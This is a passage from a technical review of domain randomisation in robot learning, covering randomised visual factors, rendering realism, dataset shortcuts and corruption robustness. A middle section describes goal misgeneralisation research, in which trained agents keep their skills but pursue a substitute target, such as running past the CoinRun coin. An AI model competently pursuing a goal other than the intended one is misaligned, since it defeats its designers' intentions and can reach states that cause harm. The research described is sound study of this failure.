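Table height mattered most, although the real tests didn't deliberately vary it. Jin and colleagues conclude that spatial variation matters more than appearance because it ties what the policy sees more closely to how it moves. The base condition suggests a more specific reading, because without any randomisation the policy failed 88% of the time on a plain white table with familiar objects and nothing in the way. Most of its failures therefore had nothing to do with tablecloths or lamps.

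A simulated table and camera never match the real ones exactly. A gripper that closes a centimetre too high misses the bottle, while an odd reflection on the table may do no harm. Training with heights that vary by up to 3 cm forces the policy to estimate the height from the image instead of relying on a fixed value, which would correct the height error in every column. This interpretation fits the numbers, but Jin and colleagues did not measure the mismatch between the simulated and real tables.

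The five separate improvements over no randomisation add up to 48 points, but randomising everything at once gained 31, so evidently some failures could be fixed by randomising any one of several factors. Adding a third factor to table height and camera position gave averages of 34% for the background, 31% for lighting and 28% for distractors. These three factors ranked in the same order when each was randomised alone.

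Distractors did the most harm at test time, yet randomising them in training helped least of the five factors, at least with 100 demonstrations per task. Training with distractors raised the average by only one point. The policy trained on everything fell from 51% in the base condition to 25% with clutter on the table, and the hammer task failed all 60 of its clutter trials under each of the seven reported settings.

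The value of randomisation also depends on the rest of the training. In a separate experiment, Jin and colleagues trained a variant of the policy by trial and error in simulation after it had learned from demonstrations. This extra training raised average real-world success from 5.6% to 33.4% when the simulator was unvaried, and to 42.8% when it was randomised. Randomisation therefore added 9 percentage points for a policy with the extra training, compared with 31 for one that only copied demonstrations.

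### How often the scene changes

In all of these runs, Jin and colleagues drew the factors once per demonstration, which they call episode-wise randomisation. They compared this with frame-wise randomisation, which redraws camera position, background and lighting at every step. Table height and distractors stayed fixed within each demonstration because changing them mid-movement would spoil the task.

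| Factor varied | Once per demonstration | Every frame | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 20.8% | 26.7% | 5.9 |
| Background | 15.4% | 21.0% | 5.6 |
| Lighting | 12.9% | 13.7% | 0.8 |

The figures are real-world averages over the five tasks. The largest single gain was for backgrounds on the cup task, from 10.2% to 23.1%.

Jin and colleagues credit the gain to the model's attention, but the number of distinct scenes may explain part of it. With one background per demonstration, a set of 100 demonstrations contains at most 100 painted scenes, even though the library holds 11,000 surfaces. The demonstrations average between 85 and 313 steps, depending on the task, so drawing a new background at every step gives roughly 8,500 to 31,000 painted scenes. The level at which the 2017 detectors broke down is well above 100 and well below 8,500. The comparison is only suggestive,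 because the networks and tasks are very different.

Counting also helps to explain why lighting gained so little. Suppose that a variant of a factor differs from the others in d independent properties, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. Then N random variants lie roughly

$$N^{-1/d}$$

apart along each property. With 100 variants the spacing is 0.01 if only one property counts, 0.2 if three do, and 0.6 if ten do. Most of what a lamp does to an image comes down to a few numbers, such as brightness, tint and the direction of the shadows, so 100 lamps cover them tolerably. A surface differs from others in grain, pattern, scale, gloss and several colours, and 100 surfaces hardly cover these at all. Even 10,000 only reduce the spacing for ten properties to 0.4.

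The formula can't be the whole explanation. It implies that no practical number of textures would ever be enough, yet DoorMan got most of its benefit from a tenth of a texture library. A model that learns to ignore texture doesn't need a near neighbour for every possible texture. It needs only enough variants that ignoring texture is easier than memorising each one. The camera result doesn't fit the counting argument either. Covering shifts of at most 1 cm in three directions should take few samples, yet frame-wise variation helped as much there as it did with backgrounds. It may have helped because moving the camera during a demonstration stops the model from associating that demonstration with a single viewpoint.

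Designers' choices reflect this uncertainty. In studies from 2026, the number of materials or textures in training runs from a few hundred to more than ten thousand. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* uses 957. *SimWeaver* (2026), which trains robots to handle cloth, uses 10,000 for its silk-grasping task and keeps 1,000 more for out-of-range tests. The same task varies the light by only 0.7 photographic stops either way, or about 0.6 to 1.6 times the normal exposure. The other four cloth tasks vary neither textures nor lighting. A high texture count therefore doesn't mean that a training set varies other factors widely.

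### Variants that look real

Rendering quality also affected transfer when Jin and colleagues repeated their five-factor training at three quality levels. Average real-world success was 38% with high-quality ray tracing, which follows the paths of light through the scene. It was 30% at medium quality, which used a form of ray tracing that needs less computation, and nearly half of that drop came from the cup task. Without ray tracing, success was 15%, the same as when they randomised only the background with good rendering. They call the 8-percentage-point gain from medium to high quality marginal, which seems too dismissive.

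Shadows may account for part of this. If a renderer draws no shadows, the training images contain no variation in shadows, however far the lamp moves. Shadows are then a fixed factor, even though the list of randomised factors includes lighting. The same holds for reflections and for the soft light that one surface casts onto another.

Older experiments by Alghonaim and Johns support the same conclusion. For scenes with known colours and no clutter, they trained networks on 30,000 images at each of eight quality levels and tested them on 100 real photographs per object. The error across the image plane fell steadily from 4.37 cm at the lowest level to 0.53 cm at the highest. Most of the improvement came from adding directional lights, which cut the error to 1.44 cm, and from better shadows, which cut it from 1.40 to 0.83 cm. A top-quality image took 27.2 milliseconds to render, against 8.4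 for the poorest, but a small number of good images still worked better than a large number of poor ones. When rendering time was short, making a quarter of the images high-quality was enough to cut the error substantially.

Realism also matters for textures. *Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) compared computer-generated patterns with textures from a library of realistic materials, and the realistic ones worked much better for locating a cube in 250 real images.

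Randomising the realistic textures cut the average error from 7.55 to 2.52 cm. Adding lighting randomisation did not reduce it further, and widening or narrowing the lighting range made little difference.

Lighting mattered far more in a November 2026 comparison. *DemoFoundry* (2026) uses a generative video model to redraw simulated demonstrations in a photorealistic style, with the appearance set by a written prompt. It trained the same vision-language-action model once on these videos and once on conventionally randomised simulation, then tested both versions on a real robot that had to put a can on a tray. Both training sets covered the changes made in the test, which were a green bottle, a new background colour and altered lighting. Under altered lighting, the model trained on generated videos succeeded in 18 of 30 trials and the other in 2 of 30, so including lighting changes in the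 conventional randomisation was evidently not enough. However, the generated videos looked more realistic in every respect, so the result can't show how much of the gap came from better lighting variants.

### Why the rankings disagree

In the humanoid study *VLK*, randomising lighting helped more than randomising camera position, the reverse of what Jin and colleagues found. The walking policy reached 87% success in simulation with only lighting randomised, 48% with only camera position randomised, and 90% with both. In Jin and colleagues' tests on a two-armed robot, camera randomisation raised the average by 14 points and lighting randomisation by 6.

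The two tests differed in their visual changes and in how much error they tolerated. In *VLK* training, the lamp intensity varied nearly fourfold and the light could come from any direction, while the camera moved by at most 2 cm and turned by at most 3°. If the test perturbations were of similar size, a policy trained without lighting randomisation faced much larger unfamiliar changes in lighting than in camera pose. A walk counts as successful if the robot stops within half a metre of its target without touching it, so a 2 cm camera shift hardly matters, whereas a gripper closing on a bottle has much less room for error.

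The ranking of visual factors can change from test to test, even within one study. Jin and colleagues found that background and camera randomisation each had a 17% success rate when the tablecloth changed. When the lamp changed, background randomisation had 17% and camera randomisation 26%. Lighting randomisation matched background randomisation under a new lamp but did worse on a new tablecloth. Distractor randomisation had the lowest overall average. Under clutter it did slightly better than both background and lighting randomisation, but with too few successes to be sure. An average over all the tests hides these differences, and it would change if half of the trials had used clutter.

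The word "camera" covers very different experiments as well.

| Study | Camera variation in training | Measured effect of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | up to 1 cm | real success up from 7% to 21% |
| *VLK* | up to 2 cm and 3° | simulated success up from 41% to 48% |
| Tobin and colleagues | a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box, up to about 6° | real error down from 2.0 to 1.3 cm |

In all of these, the camera moves only enough to cover small errors in mounting and calibration. Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026) studied much larger changes in *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies*. They placed two cameras behind the robot's shoulders, 0.8 to 1.2 m from the scene, with the direction of view varying over 50° on each side. They drew new positions for every demonstration and test. A third camera sat on the wrist. The main task was to open a cabinet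 by a small knob, and the score was how far the door opened as a percentage of what an expert program achieved.

How much this variation lowered scores depended on how the policy handled its images. A policy that labelled each patch of the image by its row and column scored 59.1 with fixed cameras and 39.5 with random ones. Once the camera moves, the same patch shows a different spot on the cabinet, so the label is no longer useful for locating it. When Nakura and colleagues instead labelled each patch with its three-dimensional position relative to the robot, the scores were 69.1 and 64.4. Compressing the whole image into one summary before choosing a movement also led to a large drop, from 60.0 to 35.1. Replacing the image-recognition part of the network made much less difference.

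These scores come from cameras drawn from the training range. On elevated and oblique views outside it, the best policy's score fell from 64.4 to 51.4. Policies given camera information in two other ways dropped from 52.8 to 45.6 and from 39.5 to 29.8. The best policy still scored highest, but it lost the most points.

The best policy needs a depth reading for every image patch and the position of each camera, both in training and in use. It tolerated calibration errors of about a centimetre and a degree, but its score fell as the depth readings became noisier. If a robot has depth sensing and calibrated cameras, its designer can accept camera changes that cut the row-and-column policy's performance by a third. On a robot with one ordinary camera and no calibration, viewpoint would be a much more important factor.

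## What happens when deployment changes something that training held fixed?

Randomising five factors still leaves many others constant. When Tobin and colleagues left only the distractors out of training, one of those constants was that no other objects appeared in the training images. The table gives the average error on real photographs, in centimetres.

| Photograph | Distractors in training | No distractors in training |
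|---|---|---|
| Object alone | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Other objects on the table | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| Object partly hidden by another | 2.4 | 7.4 |

On a bare table the two detectors' errors differ by 2 mm, so they would have seemed nearly equal in a test without clutter. With other objects on the table, the detector trained without distractors has four times the error of the other. This is probably because each of its training images showed a single object, so it could locate the target by any feature that separated an object from the table and never had to tell one shape from another.

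Tobin and colleagues trained another detector to find a can of Spam among simple geometric shapes, then tested it on a real can surrounded by food items that were absent from training. The robot picked up the can in 9 of 10 trials. The test was small, but it suggests that including some distractors in training matters more than matching them to the real clutter.

### Robot arms that saw only random surfaces

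Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, held several factors constant in training so that they could change them at test time. They trained two simulated robot arms, the Fetch and the Jaco, to reach a red ball that appeared in a new place in each attempt. Some agents saw the simulator's ordinary colours, while others saw random colours, textures and colour gradients on every surface except the ball, redrawn at every time step. During training, no agent saw a second object, a lighting change, a reflective surface or a moved camera.

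The table shows the percentage of ball positions that the agents reached within 20 time steps. All of these agents also received readings from the arm's joints.

| Change at test time | Fetch, ordinary | Fetch, randomised | Jaco, ordinary | Jaco, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| Yellow ball added | 87.5 | 99.5 | 45.1 | 98.7 |
| Blue ball added | 99.5 | 99.7 | 91.4 | 99.1 |
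| Red cube added | 24.3 | 96.3 | 25.8 | 97.0 |
| Noise added to the image | 98.8 | 97.0 | 47.8 | 89.6 |
| Reflective table or floor | 57.0 | 98.5 | 61.8 | 94.6 |
| Main lamp dimmed | 32.5 | 98.3 | 58.7 | 44.2 |
| Camera moved 20 cm | 0.0 | 15.3 | 39.9 | 35.6 |

The agents trained with ordinary colours evidently relied on redness to find the ball. A red cube cut their success to about a quarter, and a yellow ball, which also has a red component in a camera image, hurt performance more than a blue one. The randomised agents had never seen a second object either, yet the cube hardly affected them. Any surface could be reddish in their training, so redness alone did not identify the ball, and the random surfaces partly substituted for distractors.

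The randomised agents' resistance to an added object is weaker than the table suggests. Dai and colleagues repeated the test with the object in nine different places, using the best agent of each type. With the red cube, the randomised agents reached the ball 49% of the time on the Fetch and 46% on the Jaco, compared with 35% and 20% for the ordinary agents. Dai and colleagues conclude that the cube's position has little influence, because success varied little from place to place, but averages near 50% are hard to reconcile with the 96% and 97% in the main test. Randomising the surfaces helped in both tests, but how much is uncertain.

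The agents handled changes to the whole image less well. Every agent failed when the camera moved, and dimming the lamp cut the randomised Jaco agent's score to 44%, below that of the agent trained on ordinary colours. Dai and colleagues conclude that random colours and textures prepare an agent for local changes, such as an extra object, but not reliably for global ones. They point out that training never altered the light on the target itself. The agent could therefore rely on the ball's appearance, which changed when the lamp was dimmed.

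A Jaco agent with no joint readings also had trouble with the simulator's ordinary colours. It was nearly perfect in randomised scenes but reached only 65% of the positions in plain ones. Extreme randomisation can apparently leave out plain scenes, even though they ought to be just one more variation.

### A game in which only the coin stayed put

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same problem in a computer game, CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. It earns 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, and in every one the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

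Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Going to the coin and going right had earned the same reward in all 100,000 training levels, and going right is presumably easier to learn.

The share of coins collected is a poor guide to what such an agent is doing, because an agent that runs right will bump into some coins on the way. The later study *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with the same amount of training. Its agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, while a program that only moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from its skill at staying alive.

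Langosco and colleagues ran two further tests to find out what the agent was heading for. First, they compared the network's estimates of future reward on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were highest at the end of a level, and the coin made no measurable difference. Second, they replaced the end wall with one that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, although its reward estimate peaked just before the wall. So the part of the network that predicts reward had learned to associate the wall with reward, while the part that chooses movements simply moved the agent to the right.

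When deployment changes something that training held fixed, an agent may keep its skill but use it to pursue the wrong target, which is called *goal misgeneralisation*. In a *capability failure*, the agent stops doing anything sensible, for example by getting stuck. The difference matters for safety because an incompetent agent causes accidents, but a competent one pursuing the wrong target can reach states that an incompetent one would not.

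The distinction also shows why randomising other factors doesn't help. Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough to produce a robust skill, and a substitute target must match the real one in training but not in deployment. Randomising the levels produces the skill, but if the coin's position never changes, more levels only make the agent better at running to the right.

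### How many exceptions does training need?

Langosco and colleagues next put the coin in a random position in a small share of the training levels. With 2% of levels changed, the agent went for the coin far more often, and larger shares helped further.

Moving the coin a little in every level can also work. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that replicated the experiment, spread the coin over the rightmost 20% of the level during training. Its agent also found coins placed across the other 80% in testing, so the narrow training range was enough.

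The same remedy was less effective in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse agent to find a piece of cheese that always lay in the upper right corner, and it kept going to the corner when they moved the cheese. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training and enlarged the region step by step. The agent continued to use the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. One plausible explanation is that training removes a shortcut faster when the shortcut loses more reward. A runner that overshoots a coin gets nothing, but a mouse that heads for the corner can still correct its path at the end if the cheese is nearby.

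Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turned the question of shares into a theorem. Suppose the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1. In most training levels, pursuing the substitute target is also the best way to pursue the real one. In a share α of them, the two conflict. An agent that always pursues the substitute loses nothing in the ordinary levels and at most 1 in each conflicting level, so its average falls short of the best possible average by at most α. Real training stops somewhere near the optimum, say within ε of it. If

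$$\alpha\le\varepsilon$$

the misguided agent counts as a successful result of training. Suppose that deployment then contains a share β of conflicting levels, in each of which the substitute costs more than C. The agent's average loss there exceeds βC.

For example, if training stops within 0.03 of the best average, making 2% of the training levels conflicting would not be enough to rule out the shortcut. The theorem shows only that training may end with an agent that uses the shortcut. Whether it does depends on which solution the network finds first.

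Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three simple maze games under ordinary domain randomisation. In two of them, about 10% of training levels had to be conflicting before the agent pursued the right target. In the third, where the mouse had to find cheese that usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. A designer therefore can't count on CoinRun's 2% being enough in other games.

Another method trains the agent on levels where it has high *regret*, which is the best reward anyone could earn in a level minus the reward the agent earns. Levels that expose the shortcut have high regret, so the agent sees more of them. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, this worked when 1% of the levels were conflicting, and some versions worked with fewer. In a game with keys and chests, one version that had to estimate the best reward from experience did worse than plain randomisation because its estimates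 were poor.

If the training set contained no conflicting levels, choosing among its levels could not help. One version of the method still succeeded in that case when it could edit levels to create conflicting ones. So if a factor is constant across the existing levels, training needs a generator that can vary it.

### Which cue wins, and whether it lasts

When several cues fit the training data equally well, the designer would like to know in advance which one the model will use. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line at test time, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so it favoured colour over shape.

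Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in a much larger experiment. They trained 108 agents on small mazes that each contained one object, such as a red cross, then recorded which object each agent reached first in mazes with two. Each agent had 100 attempts at each of 276 pairs of objects. A single score per object, fitted separately for each agent, predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did, and a cross was the most influential feature.

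Most of the agents trained in two stages, with a different target in each. They kept their first-stage preferences after the second stage, even for features that the second target lacked. If the two targets shared a feature, such as the colour red, the agent preferred it more strongly and gave much less weight to the second target's new features. This suggests that further training that holds the same factor constant can entrench a shortcut. Designers may therefore do better to vary a factor from the start than to add the variation later, but Brown and Young did not test that, and their mazes are very simple.

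### Constants by accident: recordings from many laboratories

Recordings of real robots can hold a factor constant, just as a simulator does when nobody writes code to vary it, because a laboratory has one table and leaves its camera in place. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million recordings used to train robot policies for many tasks at once. When three such policies were told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the component datasets, all three picked up a can of cola, a task found only in another.

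To compare datasets, Xing and colleagues converted the first image of each recording into a list of numbers with two pretrained vision networks, and scaled each list to length 1. For two recordings u and v drawn at random from one dataset, the diversity score is

$$S=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-t\lVert u-v\rVert^2}\right]}$$

with t = 20 in their main comparison. If all the images look the same, the distances are zero and the score is 1. A second score uses the same formula on pairs from different datasets, so it rises as the datasets move apart. Dividing this by the diversity score measures *fragmentation*, the extent to which a pool consists of isolated islands.

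The component datasets in Open X-Embodiment scored far below ordinary image collections. Even DROID, a recent dataset designed for variety, fell short by several orders of magnitude. The score is exponential, which exaggerates such gaps. If every pair of images were a squared distance of 0.1 apart, the score would be about 7, and at 0.5 it would be about 22,000. But the robot datasets are still separate from one another, forming distinct clusters on a map of the image features, while the image collections overlap.

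The danger is that the camera position or background reveals which dataset a scene belongs to, and with it the likely task. Xing and colleagues model this with two equally large datasets that share no camera positions and no tasks. They measure how strongly the two factors go together with normalised mutual information, which is 1 if each factor determines the other and 0 if they are independent. Here it equals

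$$\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where C adds up the variety, in bits, of the camera positions and tasks within each dataset. With one camera position and one task in each dataset, C is 0 and the value is 1. With eight equally common camera positions and eight tasks in each, C is 12 and the value falls to 0.25.

The formula overstates the benefit of variety within a dataset. In the second case, the camera still identifies the dataset with certainty, and it carries one bit of information about the task in both cases. The ratio falls only because that bit is compared with more variation. Overlap between the datasets does remove the connection between camera and task, and Xing and colleagues prove a bound that drops to zero when the datasets overlap completely.

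The simulated experiments varied how diverse each group of demonstrations was and how far apart the groups were. Each training set had two groups, which differed in their object positions and range of camera angles. The test swapped the angles between the groups. Three types of policy, including a large pretrained vision-language-action model called π₀, started with no successes under swapped angles. They began to succeed as the groups became more varied or closer together, except that one policy, which took no written instruction, gained nothing from more object positions.

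Adding variety hurt performance in one experiment. Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle, so the angle identified the task. When they swapped the angles, the success rate of a small VLA dropped to zero. Drawing every factor independently, as most simulators do, avoids this correlation.

They then reproduced the problem on a real robot arm with two cameras. They trained π₀ further on recordings of two tasks, each filmed through only one of the cameras. When the policy was given the instruction for one task and images from the other task's camera, it often did the wrong task. The shortcut score is a human judgement of how far the policy follows the camera instead of the instruction.

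| Training recordings | Success with swapped camera | Shortcut score |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one camera each | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| With a third task filmed by both cameras | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| With artificial views from the other camera | 0.55 | 0.15 |

Adding the third task worked best, even though the two original tasks were still tied to their cameras. If the three tasks were equally common, guessing the task from the camera would have been right for two-thirds of the recordings instead of all, so the policy had to use the instruction as well. An image generator made the artificial views by redrawing each scene from the other camera's position. Swapping objects between scenes with image editing also helped, cutting the shortcut score on a real robot from 0.8 to 0.25.

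A more recent method, from *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), changes the model as well as the data. The method first trains an encoder on many altered versions of the same recordings, with new camera angles, surroundings and image quality, to produce the same description of the task for every version. The robot policy then learns to predict that description for the next few moments and bases its movements partly on the prediction. In a version of the swapped-angle test, the paper's basic VLA never completed the right task and had a shortcut score of 0.73. With the new method, success rose to 0.58 and the shortcut score fell to 0.05. The basic model did not train on the altered recordings, so part of the gain may come from the data alone. Either way, someone had to choose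 camera angle as a factor to alter.

### Recolouring the black objects

Object colour is easy to leave constant in real recordings because people tend to use the same props each day. For *ReShoot*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) recorded 100 demonstrations of four tasks on a robot arm, such as placing a slipper on a shelf and a cup on a teacup, using only black objects. A VLA trained on the recordings succeeded in 52.5% of trials with black objects but failed all 40 trials with the same objects in other colours.

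Their remedy applies domain randomisation to recorded video. A vision-language model describes the scene and changes one detail, such as the colour of a bowl. A video generator then redraws the whole recording to match the new description. The generator follows the outlines in the original frames, which keeps the robot and the objects roughly where they were, so the recorded movements can be reused as the correct answers. The language model also rewrites the instruction to name the new colour.

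Seven redrawn versions of each of the 100 original demonstrations added 700 training episodes. The policy trained on all 800 succeeded in 19 of 40 trials (47.5%) with the new colours, up from 0, and in 23 of 40 (57.5%) with black objects, up from 21 (52.5%). With so few trials, the gain on black objects is too small to mean much, but the gain with the new colours is clearly not chance.

A second robot learned from 43 recordings of a red cube going onto a tray, plus one version of each with a blue cube. In the test, both cubes were on the table and the robot was asked for the blue one. Adding the blue versions raised success from 0 of 21 trials to 9 of 21. With only the red cube on the table, success fell from 14 of 20 trials to 10 of 20, which could be chance or a real decline.

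These tests are in-range for the policies trained on redrawn data, because the generated images already included the new colours. They show that synthetic variation can stand in for real variation, but not how the policies would handle a colour that the generator never used. Kim, Choi and colleagues also did not compare their method with randomly shifting the colours of every image, which would take almost no extra work but which they argue is a much narrower kind of change. Their argument is strong for the red and blue cubes, where a random shift would make the picture contradict the instruction, but weaker for a black slipper, because no instruction needs to mention its colour.

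Redrawn recordings could not replace the originals. In simulation, a policy trained only on redrawn recordings succeeded in 77.0% of standard trials, compared with 96.9% for one trained on the originals. An equal mixture of the two reached 96.5% and also did better on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark of altered scenes.

### What makes a fixed factor harmless

Holding a factor fixed in training does no harm if it also stays fixed in deployment. Tobin and colleagues could keep the table height constant because their real table did not move. Xing and colleagues recommend deliberately holding constant whatever is unimportant or hard to vary, and concentrating on the factors of interest. This works only if the people who run the robot know which factors they must not change.

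When deployment changes a factor that training held fixed, the outcome depends on which shortcuts the fixed factor made reliable during training. With a fixed camera, a policy can infer an object's position on the table directly from its position in the image. The coin's fixed position made going right a reliable strategy, much as a fixed lamp would make brightness a reliable cue in the two-cue example. Tobin and colleagues could leave out image noise with almost no loss in performance, and leaving it out seems to create no such shortcut for finding an object on a table.

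Varying other factors in training prepares an agent for a change in something training held fixed only if the variation breaks the shortcut that depends on the fixed factor. In Dai and colleagues' tests, random surface colours did this for the cube, which was always red in training, because they made redness a poor guide. The random colours did not change the link between position in the image and position on the table, and the same agents failed when the camera was moved. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a new training scene helps against a shortcut only if following the shortcut there gives a worse result than pursuing the real goal. None of the 100,000 CoinRun training levels met this condition.

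How often a factor changes in use also matters, but an average can understate the damage. The randomised Fetch agent's success rate fell from 99.7% to 15.3% when the camera moved by 20 cm. If the camera were out of place in a random 1% of trials, the average success rate would drop by less than one percentage point. But a knocked camera stays out of place until somebody moves it back, so the failures would come one after another.

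## Does robustness to one kind of visual variation carry over to others?

A model can also fail on a factor that training did vary, if deployment takes the factor outside its training range or changes the scene in a related way. For example, a robot trained with randomised lamp brightness may fail in a room slightly brighter than any in training, and a robot that learned to ignore random colours may still be distracted by a television playing behind the table.

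### Past the end of the range

Packer and colleagues measured the first effect on physics instead of images. Physical properties are numbers, so it is clear which values lie outside the range. In HalfCheetah, one of their six tasks, a simulated two-legged runner has to cover 20 metres. Three of its properties could vary:

| Property | Default setting | Random setting | Extreme setting |
|---|---|---|---|
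| Motor power | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.10 | 0.50 to 0.70, or 1.10 to 1.30 |
| Torso density | 1,000 | 750 to 1,250 | 500 to 750, or 1,250 to 1,500 |
| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5, or 1.1 to 1.4 |

In an extreme episode, all three properties lie outside the random range, which is harsher than a single property drifting. Packer and colleagues trained the runner with PPO, a widely used algorithm for learning by trial and error. The runner succeeded in 97% of episodes when trained and tested on the default setting, and in 95% when trained and tested on the random setting. Its out-of-range score was 39%.

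That last figure is the geometric mean of three tests. Two of them took a runner trained only on the default setting and tested it on the random and extreme settings. Only the third tested a runner trained on the random setting in the extreme one. Packer and colleagues report just the combined score, which is compatible with anything from about 6% to 100% on the third test. They chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on the defaults would struggle in the random setting and fail in the extreme one. The randomised runner therefore probably did better than 39% on the third test, but we can't tell by how much from the published figures.

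The loss also varied a lot between tasks. PPO's score for balancing a pole on a cart fell from 100% in range to 86% out of range, while its score for a one-legged hopper fell from 40% to 10%. For a car climbing a hill, the score rose from 84% to 90%. The extreme setting contained many light cars with strong engines, which get up the hill easily. So distance from the training range alone doesn't determine how much performance drops, because some changes make the task easier. A room brighter than any in training may likewise be easier for a camera-based model than a dim one inside the range.

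One remedy in the same study is to train on the hardest tenth of the sampled environments. This raised the runner's out-of-range score from 39% to 53%, although the scores varied so much between runs that the gain is uncertain. It also lowered the score for the pole from 86% to 74%.

### From one kind of noise to another

Many kinds of change to an image can't be placed on a single scale, so none of them lies beyond another. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained separate networks on different distortions of this kind and tested each network on all the other distortions. The networks sorted photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, boat and oven, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

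Two of the distortions, uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise, look much alike to people. Uniform noise adds a random amount, within set limits, to every pixel. Salt-and-pepper noise turns a random share of the pixels pure black or white. A network trained on uniform noise beat human observers on it but scored close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better on uniform noise.

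Training on more distortions hardly helped networks handle a new one. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on eight kinds of distortion at once, including one of two types of noise, and it did well on all eight. On the other type of noise, it was right only 11 to 14% of the time, whereas a network trained on that noise was right more than 70% of the time.

A plausible reason why training on salt-and-pepper noise does not carry over to uniform noise is that salt-and-pepper noise leaves some pixels untouched. A network can learn to ignore the black and white dots and recognise the image from the remaining pixels. This does not work under uniform noise, which alters every pixel. Geirhos and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their networks are also old and were trained on a fairly small set of photographs, and the best current models handle unfamiliar distortions much better.

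### Measuring how similar two changes are

People see the two noises as similar and the networks evidently did not, so a useful measure of similarity has to come from a network. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, built one. They took a network trained on ordinary photographs and used its last internal layer, which turns an image x into a list of numbers f̂(x). They then described an alteration t, such as a blur, by how far it moves that list on average:

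$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

Two alterations count as similar if they move the list in nearly the same direction and by nearly the same amount. The distance from a training method to a test distortion is then

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

where A is a sample of 100,000 alterations that the training method produces, and c runs over versions of the test distortion. The minimum means that only the closest training alteration counts.

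Mintun and colleagues justify using the minimum distance between the training alterations and the test, rather than the average, with a small experiment. They trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels), then tested them on the noise. As they reduced the share of noise in the mixture, the average training alteration moved further from the test, but a few close examples were enough to keep the error low until the share was almost zero.

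Mintun and colleagues then built 512 training methods from nine simple alterations, five geometric and four of colour, and tested each on 15 distortions of small photographs. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, where 1 means that both rank the methods identically. It reached 0.90 for impulse noise, but was only 0.35 for pixelation, 0.33 for compression artefacts and 0.27 for brightness. The brightness result is a problem for applying the measure to domain randomisation, where lighting is one of the main factors. They suspect that brightness differs so much between ordinary photographs that an average shift represents it poorly.

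Some training variations resemble test variations in ways that are not obvious. For example, overlaying copies of a photograph shifted sideways by different amounts produces something like motion blur. A method that trains on these overlaid images therefore does better on a motion-blur test, even if its designers deliberately excluded every augmentation labelled as blur.

This raised doubts about the large improvements researchers had reported on ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark of distorted photographs. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new distortions, including checkerboards, sparkles and ripples, and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They set the strengths so that an ordinarily trained network made about as many errors on the new set as on ImageNet-C. The table gives error rates in per cent, and the gain over ordinary training in percentage points.

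| Training method | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, dissimilar set | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, dissimilar set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | | |
| AutoAugment (learned mix of simple edits) | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (photographs in painted styles) | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix (blends of several edited copies) | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
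| ANT (noise learned to be as harmful as possible) | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment (edits inside another network) | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix did equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the dissimilar set AugMix kept more than half of its advantage over ordinary training, while Patch Gaussian kept about an eighth. AugMix combines many kinds of edit, so some of them are more likely to resemble a new distortion. The small gains of Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment on the dissimilar set depended on two of the ten distortions. Without those two, Patch Gaussian's error would have been 57.2% and AutoAugment's 57.3%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training.

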